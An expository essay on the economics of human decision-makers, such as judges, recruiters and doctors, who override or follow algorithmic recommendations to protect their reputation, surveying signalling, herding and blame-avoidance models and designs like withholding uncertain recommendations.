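# Overriding or following an algorithm's recommendation for reputation's sake, and what institutions can do about it

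## What makes an override strategic

Bail judges, loan officers, radiologists and recruiters often get advice from an algorithm but make the final decision themselves. Suppose a recruiter is filling a call-centre job. She sees each applicant's online test result as a colour, with green for high potential, yellow for moderate and red for the lowest rating. She hires a yellow applicant even though a green one is available.

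Her employer would like to know why. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), a study of 15 firms that used a test of this kind, explains that a firm cannot tell whether a manager who hires a low scorer has private evidence about the candidate, is biased, or is simply mistaken. The recruiter may also have been thinking of her own reputation. If she always follows the test, her manager may wonder what she adds to it. A more cautious colleague might instead hire the green applicant while privately sure that the yellow one is better, because nobody gets into trouble for following the test.

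A prediction is an algorithm's estimate of what will happen, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. A recommendation is an action that the system advises. People choose the rule that turns predictions into recommendations, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that many different recommendations can fit the same predictions. Judges in Kentucky, for example, already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a new law took effect in June 2011. The law added a recommendation to set no money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Legislators could have limited that recommendation to low-risk defendants without changing the scores.

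An override is a final choice that differs from the recommendation, and deference is a final choice that follows it. Neither word implies a motive. Reliance is narrower than deference. It is how often a decision-maker adopts the recommendation after first leaning another way. A recruiter who would have picked the recommended applicant anyway defers to the test without relying on it.

### Four reasons for the same choice

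The recruiter may have private information, meaning she knows something about the applicant that the test does not measure. For example, a former employer may have given the yellow applicant an excellent reference. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the use of such information as the hope behind human oversight of algorithms. The worry is that human discretion also brings back the biases and mistakes that led people to introduce the algorithm.

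She may instead be mistaken. A warm interview can feel like strong evidence even when it doesn't predict how long someone will stay in a call-centre job.

A decision-maker may also override an algorithm because her goals differ from its builders' goals. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. Young defendants tend to get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges were systematically lenient with them anyway, as courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge can correctly predict that a nineteen-year-old will reoffend and still think prison is wrong for him. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, conclude that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges mispredict.

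Finally, she may care how the choice looks to an observer, meaning anyone whose opinion affects her pay, job, standing or legal risk. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who override a better algorithm because overriding can signal skill. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people disregarded AI advice out of concern for how others would see them, even when those perceptions had no monetary consequences.

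Only this last reason makes an override strategic. A recruiter's choice is strategic if it would change when her manager saw or rewarded something different, with everything she knows about the applicant and the algorithm held fixed. A recruiter acting on private information or a mistaken belief hires the same person whether or not anyone is looking at the test colours. The same test shows whether deference is strategic.

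In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) applied the test to freelance workers by varying whether an evaluator could see how often they switched to an AI's answer. The test is harder to apply outside experiments, because visibility rarely changes on its own. Public scrutiny of elected judges rises as an election approaches, but so does what they stand to lose, so any change in their decisions is hard to attribute to visibility alone. Being watched may also make people think harder, which changes their information as well as their visibility.

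### Algorithm aversion

Most earlier explanations of why people reject good algorithms were psychological. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave its name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one. In the first of its five studies, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Others made their own forecasts, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

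The model forecast much better than the participants did. In the MBA task, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than they did.

The participants had hardly anyone to impress, because the bonus depended on accuracy and no evaluator judged their choice of method. So people can reject a better algorithm without a reputational motive, and presumably some overrides in real workplaces lack one too. Much of the effect seems to come from mistaken belief, since the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, while larger human errors mostly didn't lower their confidence in the human. But mistaken belief can't explain all of it, because most participants who were equally confident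 in both still bet on the human. Perhaps they liked using human judgement, which would count as a different goal.

The tendency is not universal either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and note that the public widely relies on algorithmic advice, from spell-checkers to automated financial advisers. "Algorithm aversion" describes a pattern of behaviour, and a strategic override can fit that pattern. Weitzner keeps the term but gives the behaviour a different cause, since the workers who override the algorithm in that model are fully rational.

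### The threshold rule

An override can have more than one motive. A recruiter may have a hunch about the yellow applicant that is too weak to act on by itself, but act on it because she also wants her manager to see her using her judgement. Almog built a small model to analyse the freelancers' choices. It puts the hunch and the reputational motive on one scale.

A decision-maker first forms her own answer, with confidence *p* that it is right. She then sees a recommendation that is right with probability κ. If the two agree, she has nothing to decide. If they differ, she is right with probability *p* if she keeps her answer and κ if she switches. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever *p* ≤ κ, and she will do so if observers judge her on accuracy alone.

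Now let the observer see her reliance as well. Write the observer's assessment of her as *S*(*a*, *r*), where *a* is her accuracy and *r* is the share of cases in which she switched. Switching in one more case changes her expected number of right answers by κ − *p* and adds one switch. She gains from it if

(κ − *p*) × ∂*S*/∂*a* + ∂*S*/∂*r* ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

*p* ≤ κ − λ, where λ = −(∂*S*/∂*r*) / (∂*S*/∂*a*).

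λ (lambda) is the reputational penalty she expects for each switch, in units of accuracy, whether or not the observer would really impose it. At λ = 0.10, she expects ten switches to hurt her reputation as much as one wrong answer.

If κ = 0.80 and λ = 0.10, her threshold for keeping her own answer falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If she is 75 per cent confident in her answer, she keeps it, even though the recommendation has an 80 per cent chance of being right. She gives up five percentage points of accuracy to avoid a visible switch.

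The threshold can also rise. Following the recommendation may bring blame protection, meaning that a bad outcome does the decision-maker less personal harm if the choice was the recommended one. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe a related pressure, in which the decision-maker treats the recommendation as a default and expects a penalty for deviating from it, as when a doctor fears the consequences of departing from recommended procedures. Blame protection makes λ negative in the model. If it is worth 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.90.

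| Confidence in her own answer | Observers judge accuracy only (threshold 0.80) | Observers penalise reliance (threshold 0.70) | Following brings protection (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | switches | switches | switches |
| 0.75 | switches | keeps, losing 5 points | switches |
| 0.85 | keeps | keeps | switches, losing 5 points |
| 0.95 | keeps | keeps | keeps |

The total loss depends on how often her confidence falls between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose that, when she disagrees with the algorithm, her confidence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A λ of 0.10 then changes her choice in a fifth of the disagreements, with an average loss of five points in each, or one point across all disagreements. Doubling λ doubles both the number of affected cases and the average loss in each, so the total rises to four points. In this model, the loss is therefore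 small under mild reputational pressure but grows quickly as the pressure increases.

The rule ignores the information in the disagreement itself, which would make a fully Bayesian decision-maker less sure of both answers. Almog sets this aside because the AI is a black box to its user. The omission can change the results, so the directions in the table are more reliable than the exact numbers. In a yes-or-no case with even starting odds and independent errors, her 0.75 answer is right and the recommendation wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the reverse has probability 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. When they disagree, then, she is right about 43 per cent of the time and the algorithm about 57 per cent. Without a penalty she would still switch whenever *p* ≤ κ, but keeping the 0.75 answer now lowers her chance of being right by 14 percentage points, and a λ of 0.10 would no longer be enough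 to make her keep it.

### Career concerns

One source of λ is career concerns, meaning a worker's wish for current or future employers to think them able. In Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), employers learn about a worker's ability over time by observing performance. No contract ties pay to results, but each period's wage depends on the output employers expect, and so on how able they think the worker is. Current performance therefore affects future wages, which gives the worker a reason to improve it through actions that employers can't observe. Career concerns can help or harm the firm, depending on how well the worker's interest in reputation aligns with the firm's interest in its returns.

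If an employer judges a recruiter only by how her hires turn out, her interest in looking able is fairly well aligned with hiring well. Once the employer also sees the test colours, it can judge her ability by when she overrides them too, and she can change her overrides to look more able without hiring anyone better. Career concerns could push her either to follow the test or to override it. Heavy use of AI might signal adaptability and skill with technology, as Almog notes, or it might suggest a lack of effort, judgement or competence.

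### Why records of overrides don't reveal the motive

The number of overrides is weak evidence of strategic behavior by itself, though an employer who suspects such behavior will probably start by counting them. A recruiter may override often because she has good private information or because she is overconfident. She may override rarely because the algorithm is excellent or because she is protecting herself. Some apparent overrides may also not be real. Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after a green one had turned the job down appears in their data to have overridden the test.

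Results after overrides are more informative, but they mainly show how good the choices were. Two decision-makers might each override a recommendation that is right 80 per cent of the time, in favour of answers that are right 75 per cent of the time. One knows the odds but overrides because she is afraid of looking dependent on the algorithm. The other believes her answers are right 90 per cent of the time and isn't thinking about observers at all. Both are right equally often, so we can't tell from their results which one was protecting her reputation. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges in one large US city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and suggest that these judges handled private information badly and overreacted to salient events. Weitzner accepts that mistakes may explain part of this, but argues that reputational concerns could also produce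 it.

Often nobody sees the outcome that would show whether a decision was right, such as how a rejected applicant would have done in the job or whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. The decision-maker's own choices determine which outcomes anyone observes, and the observed cases are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a consultant to a company that was exploring automated microlending. Repayment data showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but not when the officer had refused one that the algorithm would have approved, because no loan was made.

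Suppose an algorithm would approve 600 loan applicants, but loan officers approved only 500 of them, of whom 50 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted, so the algorithm's default rate could be anywhere from 8 to 25 per cent. A randomised trial that gives the algorithm's advice in some cases and not in others partly solves this problem. D'Amour explains that such a trial can show whether people decide better with the advice than without it, but that researchers can still only put bounds on how well the algorithm would do alone.

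Missing outcomes affect the decision-maker's incentives too. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, observes that a mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but no one can see that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed described this imbalance and said that a release that goes wrong has larger consequences for the judge. A recommendation to release may therefore help a judge regardless of its accuracy, because, as Albright suggests, whoever designed the recommendation then takes some of the blame for a bad outcome.

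## Models in which overriding shows skill

The threshold rule takes the reputational penalty for each switch as given. Weitzner derives a reputational penalty from what a manager can correctly infer when a worker follows or overrides an algorithm.

Suppose a company asks a worker in its treasury department to forecast whether cash flow will rise or fall next quarter, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The worker has a private signal, her own best guess, which is right with probability v_H if she is high-skill and v_L if she is low-skill. She knows her type, but her manager doesn't and initially considers the two types equally likely. The company also has an algorithm whose forecast is right with probability α. All three probabilities are above one half, and the algorithm is more accurate than a low-skill worker but less accurate than a high-skill one (v_L < α < v_H). Because the job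 is only to forecast, the algorithm's forecast is also its recommendation.

The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, then the worker's forecast, and finally the actual cash flow, but never her private signal. He then works out the probability that she is high-skill. She isn't paid directly for being right and cares only about this probability, which is her reputation. Weitzner interprets it as her next wage, as in other models of career concerns.

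The manager wants correct forecasts, so he would prefer that a low-skill worker always report the algorithm's forecast and a high-skill worker always report her own.

### Why workers are honest without an algorithm

In an example that starts without the algorithm, a low-skill worker's signal is right with probability v_L = 0.55 and a high-skill worker's with probability v_H = 0.62. If everyone reports honestly, a correct forecast raises the worker's reputation from 0.50 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.55) = 0.53, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.45) = 0.46. Even a low-skill worker's signal is more likely to be right than wrong, so she does better by reporting it than the opposite.

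Both types predict a rise half the time, so the forecast alone doesn't reveal a worker's type. A worker can look skilled only by being right, and therefore has the same interest as the manager.

### Why efficient use collapses

Workers now also have an algorithm with α = 0.60. When a low-skill worker disagrees with it, her own signal is right only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a high-skill worker. Efficient use therefore requires that only high-skill workers override the algorithm.

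If the manager expects efficient use, he takes any override as proof that the worker is high-skill, whatever happens to cash flow afterwards, and her reputation rises to 1. If she follows the algorithm, her reputation is only 0.38 when the forecast is right and 0.28 when it is wrong, because every low-skill worker also follows. Both types would therefore always override, even when their own signal agreed with the algorithm's. This would make the manager's expectation false, so efficient use can't be an equilibrium, in which everyone responds optimally to correct beliefs.

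The result holds for any accuracies in the assumed order, because an action that only skilled people take can't remain a sign of skill if others can imitate it without penalty.

### The equilibrium

What does happen is that low-skill workers override some of the time. Weitzner shows that there is only one equilibrium in which a correct forecast always earns a better reputation than a wrong one. (As in other models where talk is free, there are also equilibria in which the manager ignores the forecasts and the worker has no reason to make them informative.)

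In this equilibrium, high-skill workers always report their own signal. Low-skill workers follow the algorithm when their signal agrees with it, because an override would then usually be wrong. When their signal differs from the algorithm's, they follow the algorithm with probability γ and otherwise override it. The table below shows the manager's resulting beliefs, with values from Weitzner's numerical example in the last column.

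| Worker's choice | Result | Probability that she is high-skill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | right | v_H / (v_H + (1 − γ)v_L) | 0.534 |
| Override | wrong | (1 − v_H) / ((1 − v_H) + (1 − γ)(1 − v_L)) | 0.462 |
| Follow | right | v_H / (v_H + v_L + γ(1 − v_L)) | 0.527 |
| Follow | wrong | (1 − v_H) / ((1 − v_H) + (1 − v_L) + γv_L) | 0.453 |

The first row comes from the cases in which the algorithm is wrong. A high-skill worker has the right signal with probability v_H and always reports it. A low-skill worker has the right signal with probability v_L, but reports it only a fraction 1 − γ of the time. The two types are equally common, so a worker who correctly overrides is high-skill with probability v_H / (v_H + (1 − γ)v_L).

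Write *R* for these reputations, and *q* for the chance that a low-skill worker's signal is right when it disagrees with the algorithm's:

*q* = (1 − α)v_L / ((1 − α)v_L + α(1 − v_L)).

She will mix between following and overriding only if both give her the same expected reputation:

*q* × *R*(override, right) + (1 − *q*) × *R*(override, wrong) = (1 − *q*) × *R*(follow, right) + *q* × *R*(follow, wrong).

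This indifference condition determines γ. If γ were 0, overriding and following would earn the same reputation for the same result, and following would be the better choice because the algorithm is right more often. If γ were 1, overriding would prove skill. The advantage of following shrinks steadily as γ rises, so it disappears at exactly one value between 0 and 1.

With v_L = 0.55, α = 0.60 and v_H = 0.62, γ is 0.0148. A low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm overrides it more than 98 per cent of the time.

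This extreme result arises because the two types are so similar. A worker who is right 62 per cent of the time is hard to tell from one who is right 55 per cent of the time, so a correct forecast earns only about 7 points more reputation than a wrong one. Overriding lowers a low-skill worker's chance of being right by 10 percentage points, which reduces her expected reputation by about 0.7 of a point. But for the same forecast outcome, overriding earns about 0.7 of a point more than following. In the threshold rule, the manager's inferences produce a λ of about 0.10.

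The manager would learn almost nothing by counting overrides here. Low-skill workers override in 48.3 per cent of all forecasts and high-skill workers in 47.6 per cent, so frequent overriding is, if anything, a slight sign of low skill. It is a sign of high skill only when the manager compares workers who got the same result.

According to Weitzner, small differences in the quality of low-skill workers' signals can take the place of a random choice about whether to follow the algorithm. Those with the better signals override and the rest follow, and the manager sees much the same pattern as if they had chosen at random.

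### How much accuracy the firm loses

Averaged over both types, the worker's forecast is right with probability

½(αγ + v_H + (1 − γ)v_L).

In the example, the worker with the algorithm forecasts correctly 58.5% of the time. The algorithm alone would be correct 60% of the time, and efficient use of both would raise this to 61%. Compared with the worker alone, the algorithm adds only about four correct forecasts in every 10,000, while efficient use would add 250.

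The ratio of those two numbers is γ. This is true in general, because the algorithm contributes ½γ(α − v_L) and would contribute ½(α − v_L) if used efficiently. So γ is the share of the algorithm's potential benefit that the firm gets.

The table below shows how bad the problem is when workers differ more in skill. It gives the solution to the same condition with v_L still at 0.55 and a high-skill worker who is right 90 per cent of the time.

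| α | v_H | γ | Worker alone | Algorithm alone | Worker with algorithm | Efficient use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.610 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.725 | 0.600 | 0.728 | 0.750 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.751 | 0.800 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.725 | 0.800 | 0.793 | 0.850 |

Results are now much stronger evidence of skill, so a low-skill worker has more to lose by being wrong and follows the algorithm more often. But in the last row, the firm still loses nearly half of the algorithm's potential benefit and would again do slightly better with the algorithm alone.

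That can happen only if the algorithm is more accurate than the average worker (½(v_L + v_H) < α). Proposition 5 in the July 2024 version of the paper reverses this inequality, but the proposition's wording and the numerical example both give the correct direction. If the average worker is more accurate than the algorithm, the two together always outperform the algorithm alone.

The lower three rows also show that workers override a weaker algorithm more. This is a mistake from the manager's point of view, because low-skill workers should follow any algorithm that is even slightly better than they are. Weitzner gives two reasons why workers do it. Overriding a weak algorithm reduces accuracy less, so a low-skill worker loses less by pretending to be skilled. High-skill workers also disagree with a weak algorithm more often and so override it more, which makes an override a better sign of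 skill and gives low-skill workers more reason to imitate it.

The proof relies only on the first reason. None of the four reputations in the earlier table contains α, so once the manager knows the result, the algorithm's accuracy doesn't change what he concludes from an override. The second reason would matter if he had to judge the worker before knowing the result.

Weitzner took the idea for this prediction from *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), in which Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists were less likely to follow an algorithm when its prediction was more uncertain. The finding fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because a radiologist who did not care about her reputation should also give less weight to an uncertain prediction.

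Weitzner also infers that reputational overriding makes pay less sensitive to the algorithm's accuracy than it would be under efficient use. If pay depends on how much a worker improves on the algorithm, a better algorithm should reduce pay, but workers also override a better algorithm less, which offsets part of the fall. The table doesn't support this inference. As α rises from 0.60 to 0.80 with v_H at 0.90, the worker's contribution falls by about 0.135, from 0.128 to slightly below zero. Under efficient use, it falls by only 0.10, from 0.15 to 0.05.

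### Workers who don't know how skilled they are

The model belongs to a family in which an expert's concern for her reputation distorts her advice. In most of these models, that concern pushes her to conform. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers ignore what they privately know and copy other managers' investment decisions, which economists call reputational herding. This wastes information, but it is rational for a manager who cares about her reputation in the labour market.

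One manager decides whether to invest, and a second manager sees the decision before making her own. Each is either "smart" and receives an informative signal, or "dumb" and receives noise. The crucial difference from Weitzner's model is that neither manager knows which she is. Smart managers also tend to get the same signal because they "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, a lecture summarising the model. If the second manager contradicts the first, observers suspect that at least one of them is dumb, so she copies the first manager's decision.

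Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding doesn't require the signals to be correlated in this way, except in a special case. A manager who doesn't know her own type wants to choose whichever option is more likely to prove right. Once the public evidence for one option is stronger than an average manager's signal, even a manager with a contrary signal expects that option to prove right. She therefore chooses it, and her choice doesn't reveal her signal.

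We can replace the first manager with an algorithm and keep Weitzner's numbers. A worker who doesn't know her skill has a signal that is right, on average, with probability ½(0.55 + 0.62) = 0.585. The algorithm is right with probability 0.60, so she should always follow it. A worker who knows her skill is low overrides the same algorithm in more than 98 per cent of disagreements. The accuracies and the manager's interest in skill are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the worker knows about her own skill.

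The firm is better off with the worker who doesn't know, because her forecasts are right 60 per cent of the time instead of 58.5. However, the firm gives up what high-skill workers could have added.

However, workers who don't know their own skill defer to the algorithm only if it is more accurate than the average worker. In the rows of the table with v_H = 0.90, the average worker is right 72.5 per cent of the time. These workers all follow an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time, but all rely on their own signals when the algorithm is right 70 per cent of the time. With the weaker algorithm, the firm would do better if workers knew their skill (0.751 against 0.725).

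In the model from Avery and Chevalier's *Herding over the career* (1999), managers with no private information about their ability herd, while those with enough of it "anti-herd", meaning that they contradict others more than the evidence justifies. If people learn how good they are as they gain experience, the same person could follow too much early in her career and override too much later.

In these models, whether a worker overrides or defers depends on how much she knows about her own skill that the observer doesn't. It is hard to say how much of this private knowledge is realistic to assume. A new recruiter probably has little idea whether she is better than a hiring test. A radiologist with twenty years of follow-up scans has a much better idea, but so do her colleagues, and she has nothing to signal to an observer who already knows her skill. Weitzner similarly says that the model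 suits important decisions that don't come up too often, because otherwise the firm soon learns how skilled the worker is.

In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) assume that an expert is most valuable when she is the only smart one. If this extra value is large enough, an expert who speaks second contradicts the first to stand apart. The assumption seems especially apt for someone working beside an algorithm, since an employer has little reason to pay for a second source that always agrees with the first.

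In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a listener actively selects among speakers, which can undo the pressure to herd. Much as in Weitzner, experts tell the truth, and an unskilled "quack" may contradict what the listener already believes instead of pandering to it.

Weitzner also assumes that the algorithm and the worker make independent mistakes, but notes that developers often train algorithms on experts' assessments. Such an algorithm may share the experts' errors. High-skill workers would then disagree with it less often, and an override would be a weaker sign of skill. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a model of decision-makers who watch other experts, herding is likewise more common when the experts' information is highly correlated. It is less common among people who already have a high reputation, partly because their reputation makes them more confident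 in their own signals.

### Avoiding the advice altogether

A worker who wants to look independent can also choose never to ask for advice. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studies decision-makers who care about their reputations and can consult advisers. These decision-makers contradict public information, including other people's recommendations, too often, and some refuse advice even though it is free. Even an adviser who cares only about the outcome will bias her recommendation, because she expects the decision-maker to depart from it. The people who build an algorithm could be tempted to do the same, for example by exaggerating a risk score that they expect judges to discount, which would mislead any judge who took the score at face value.

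Dai and Singh (2020), in *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, look at doctors who decide whether to order a diagnostic test, a term that in their paper includes AI tools. A doctor sees a patient and forms a hunch. Able doctors have more accurate hunches, and each doctor knows how able she is. The test would reveal the patient's true condition, at some cost to the patient. Other doctors see whether she tested and what she diagnosed, and use this to judge her ability, which affects how many patients they refer to her. She values both the patient's welfare *U* and her own reputation:

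φ*U* + (1 − φ)*r*β,

where φ is the weight she puts on the patient, *r* is what a reputation for high ability is worth to her, and β is the probability that her peers assign to her being able.

If everyone knew how able each doctor was, able and less able doctors would both test when they were uncertain enough to justify the cost, and able doctors would test somewhat less. When ability is hidden, the two types behave visibly differently in only one kind of equilibrium, where the able doctor skips the test and the less able doctor orders it. The able doctor skips it even for some patients who need it, because testing would make her look less able.

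This is the reverse of Weitzner's result, where the high-skill worker does the right thing and the low-skill worker distorts her forecast. The results differ because a less able doctor who imitates an able one by skipping the test puts her patients at risk. Suppose that, without the test, the able doctor misdiagnoses one patient in ten and the less able doctor three in ten. A doctor who cares about her patients finds the higher error rate much harder to accept, so the less able doctor orders the test and accepts a lower reputation. Weitzner's worker has no patients to worry about, and the only drawback of imitation is that a few more errors hurt her reputation.

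This explanation works only if the reputational reward is moderate. If the reward is small, the able doctor has no reason to sacrifice her patients' interests for it. If it is very large, the less able doctor also skips the test, so skipping it no longer shows which doctor is able.

The model also implies that doctors who care more about their patients may more often test too little. A caring but less able doctor is less tempted to imitate an able one by skipping a test, which makes skipping a more credible sign of ability. Paying doctors to test, or making them more afraid of malpractice suits, can sometimes backfire, presumably because this also gives less able doctors more reason not to skip.

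The assumption that the test reveals the truth is strong for an AI tool. It means that no doctor in the model overrides the tool after using it, and all the strategic behaviour comes earlier. An employer who searched the records for strategic overrides would miss this behaviour, because a doctor who doesn't open the tool leaves no recommendation on file to override.

### When results stay hidden

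In Weitzner's model, the manager always learns whether the forecast was right. Weitzner notes that the model applies to investment decisions only if the firm can tell how the investments it didn't make would have turned out. That is plausible when success depends mostly on market conditions, but much less so for bail, lending or hiring, where outcomes are seen only for the people who were released, given a loan or hired (the selective labels problem).

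Two recent models of expert advice show how this changes the incentives. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), an adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The risky option gains *g* if it succeeds and loses ℓ if it fails, so an adviser who puts the chance of success at *c* expects it to be worth *cg* − (1 − *c*)ℓ. Only risky advice produces evidence about her ability. For an adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend the risky option, having her ability tested is worth less, on average, than leaving it untested, so she recommends the safe option in some cases where the risky one has positive expected value.

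Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, adds that clients don't always act on risky advice, and are more likely to when the expert has a strong reputation. For any given reputation, the expert recommends the risky option only if her signal is above a threshold. The model describes when concern for reputation pushes her towards the safe option.

Neither model includes an algorithm, but both are easy to extend to a case where one makes the recommendations. Suppose refusing a loan is the safe option for a loan officer, since it produces no evidence about her. Concern for her reputation then gives her a reason to override the algorithm when it recommends approval and to follow it when it recommends refusal. Weitzner's worker has a reason to override in both cases. Records that separate overrides towards the safe option from overrides towards the risky one could therefore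 help distinguish the two motives.

Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, models judges who want an evaluator to think they interpret the law well. The evaluator learns whether a judge was right only if someone appeals. Because the ruling affects the chance of an appeal, a judge deciding how to rule is also choosing how likely she is to be checked.

### When the algorithm beats every worker

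Weitzner assumes that high-skill workers are better than the algorithm, and defends this partly by noting that a firm would otherwise not need the worker's information. This assumption may be false in many tasks, or may soon become so. Does the argument then fail?

If α is above v_H, efficient use means that everybody follows the algorithm, including skilled workers. The proof that efficient use is impossible relied on skilled workers overriding, so it doesn't apply here. Everyone following can now be an equilibrium, provided that the manager wouldn't think better of a worker who overrode.

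But the equilibrium with overriding also remains. With v_L still at 0.55 and v_H at 0.62, but α raised to 0.70, low-skill workers who disagree with the algorithm now follow it about 5 per cent of the time. High-skill workers still override it whenever they disagree, though they are right only 41 per cent of the time when they do. The combined forecast is right about 59 per cent of the time, 11 percentage points less than the algorithm alone. In Weitzner's original example, the shortfall was only 1.5 points.

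High-skill workers override here because the manager still, correctly, treats overriding as a sign of confidence. A high-skill worker who contradicts the algorithm is right 41 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a low-skill worker, so overriding is less risky for her. The freelancers in Almog's experiment similarly worried that visibly relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

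How managers interpret an override determines which of the two equilibria a workplace ends up in. A manager who knows that the algorithm outperforms everyone on his staff could treat every override as a mistake, and if his staff knew this, they would have no reputational reason to override. But he would have to stick to this policy despite the temptation to promote workers who override and turn out to be right, since they are more likely than average to be skilled.

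## Models in which following protects against blame

A manager who holds failed overrides against his staff may stop them from showing off, but he may also make them follow advice they think is worse. Suppose a doctor thinks the treatment she prefers has a 15 per cent chance of failing and the one the algorithm recommends has a 20 per cent chance. If the treatment fails, she receives 1 unit of blame if she followed the recommendation and 1.5 if she overrode it, because an override is harder to defend against a complaint. Her expected blame is 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 if she overrides and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 if she follows, so she follows the advice she thinks is worse.

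She would override only if her own choice failed less than 13.3 per cent of the time (0.20 / 1.5). In the threshold rule, the confidence she needs to keep her own answer rises from 80 to about 87 per cent, so λ is about −0.07. She only wants to avoid blame, whereas the workers in Weitzner's model want to look skilled. As a result, treatment fails for five more patients in every hundred like this one.

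### A penalty for being wrong against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this kind of penalty into a general model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is safe and releasing him is risky. The judge has a private signal, such as how the defendant answers questions in court. The algorithm has its own signal, such as patterns in a large database of past defendants, but the judge sees only its recommendation.

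Let *J* be the harm to society from jailing a defendant who would have caused no trouble, and *F* the harm from releasing one who commits a crime or misses court. A judge who weighed these harms as society does would release anyone whose risk of doing either was at most *J* / (*J* + *F*). She would still use the recommendation, because it is evidence about that risk.

In the model, the recommendation is also a reference point, which makes deviating from it costly. If the judge releases someone against a recommendation to jail him and he then offends, she bears an extra personal cost *D*. After such a recommendation, the highest risk she will accept falls to

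*J* / (*J* + *F* + *D*).

If all three losses are equal, she now releases only defendants whose risk is at most one in three, instead of one in two. A similar penalty for wrongly jailing someone against a recommendation to release him would raise the risk she accepts.

The judge's private information can affect the outcome only through her choice, so some of it is lost when the penalty changes that choice. Suppose a defendant's answers reassure her, and she puts his risk at 40 per cent even after taking the recommendation into account. She should release him, but she jails him, just as a judge who had heard nothing reassuring would. The penalty matters most in hard cases, because if she were certain that he would cause no trouble, she would have no penalty to fear.

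One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples makes it possible to calculate the damage. Each signal is a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome of a release is bad whenever the two add up to 1 or more. With equal costs for both errors, the judge alone would be wrong in 25 per cent of cases, and so would the algorithm alone. Solving the example gives these error rates when they work together:

| Penalty for a failed release against advice | Algorithm recommends jail in half of cases | Best split between "jail" and "release" | Best split with "no recommendation" added |
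|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Equal to the cost of the error | 13.2% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| So large that she never risks it | 18.8% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

A moderate penalty does little harm here, much as a small λ did in the threshold rule. If wrongly jailing someone against advice also carried an equally prohibitive penalty, the judge would always follow the algorithm, ignoring her own signal, and the error rate would return to 25 per cent. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a recommendation can be worse than none, for example when the penalties are high and the algorithm has much less information than the judge.

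### Withholding some recommendations

If the algorithm's designer can't remove the penalty, she can change how often it applies. In the bottom row of the table, recommending jail in a third of cases instead of half reduces errors from 18.8 to 16.7 per cent, because the judge faces fewer recommendations that she is afraid to override.

McLaughlin and Spiess's main proposal is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when it is unsure. This helps even a judge who doesn't fear blame, because she can infer from the missing recommendation that the algorithm's evidence is mixed. It helps a fearful judge more, since she has no recommendation to deviate from and can use her own signal freely. The proposal improves on the best two-way split by 4.2 percentage points when there is no penalty and by 6.7 when the penalty is prohibitive.

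Withholding is harder to justify when the judge would otherwise see a full risk score, because hiding the score deprives her of information. It can still help if she reads a recommendation into the score. A score just above the cut-off hardly favours jail, but if she releases the defendant and he offends, she faces the full penalty. Hiding the scores nearest the cut-off therefore removes little information and frees her to use her own information. Similarly, adding an explicit recommendation to a score she already sees tells her nothing new and can only distort her choice, provided that she otherwise weighs errors as society does. Kentucky's 2011 law added such a recommendation.

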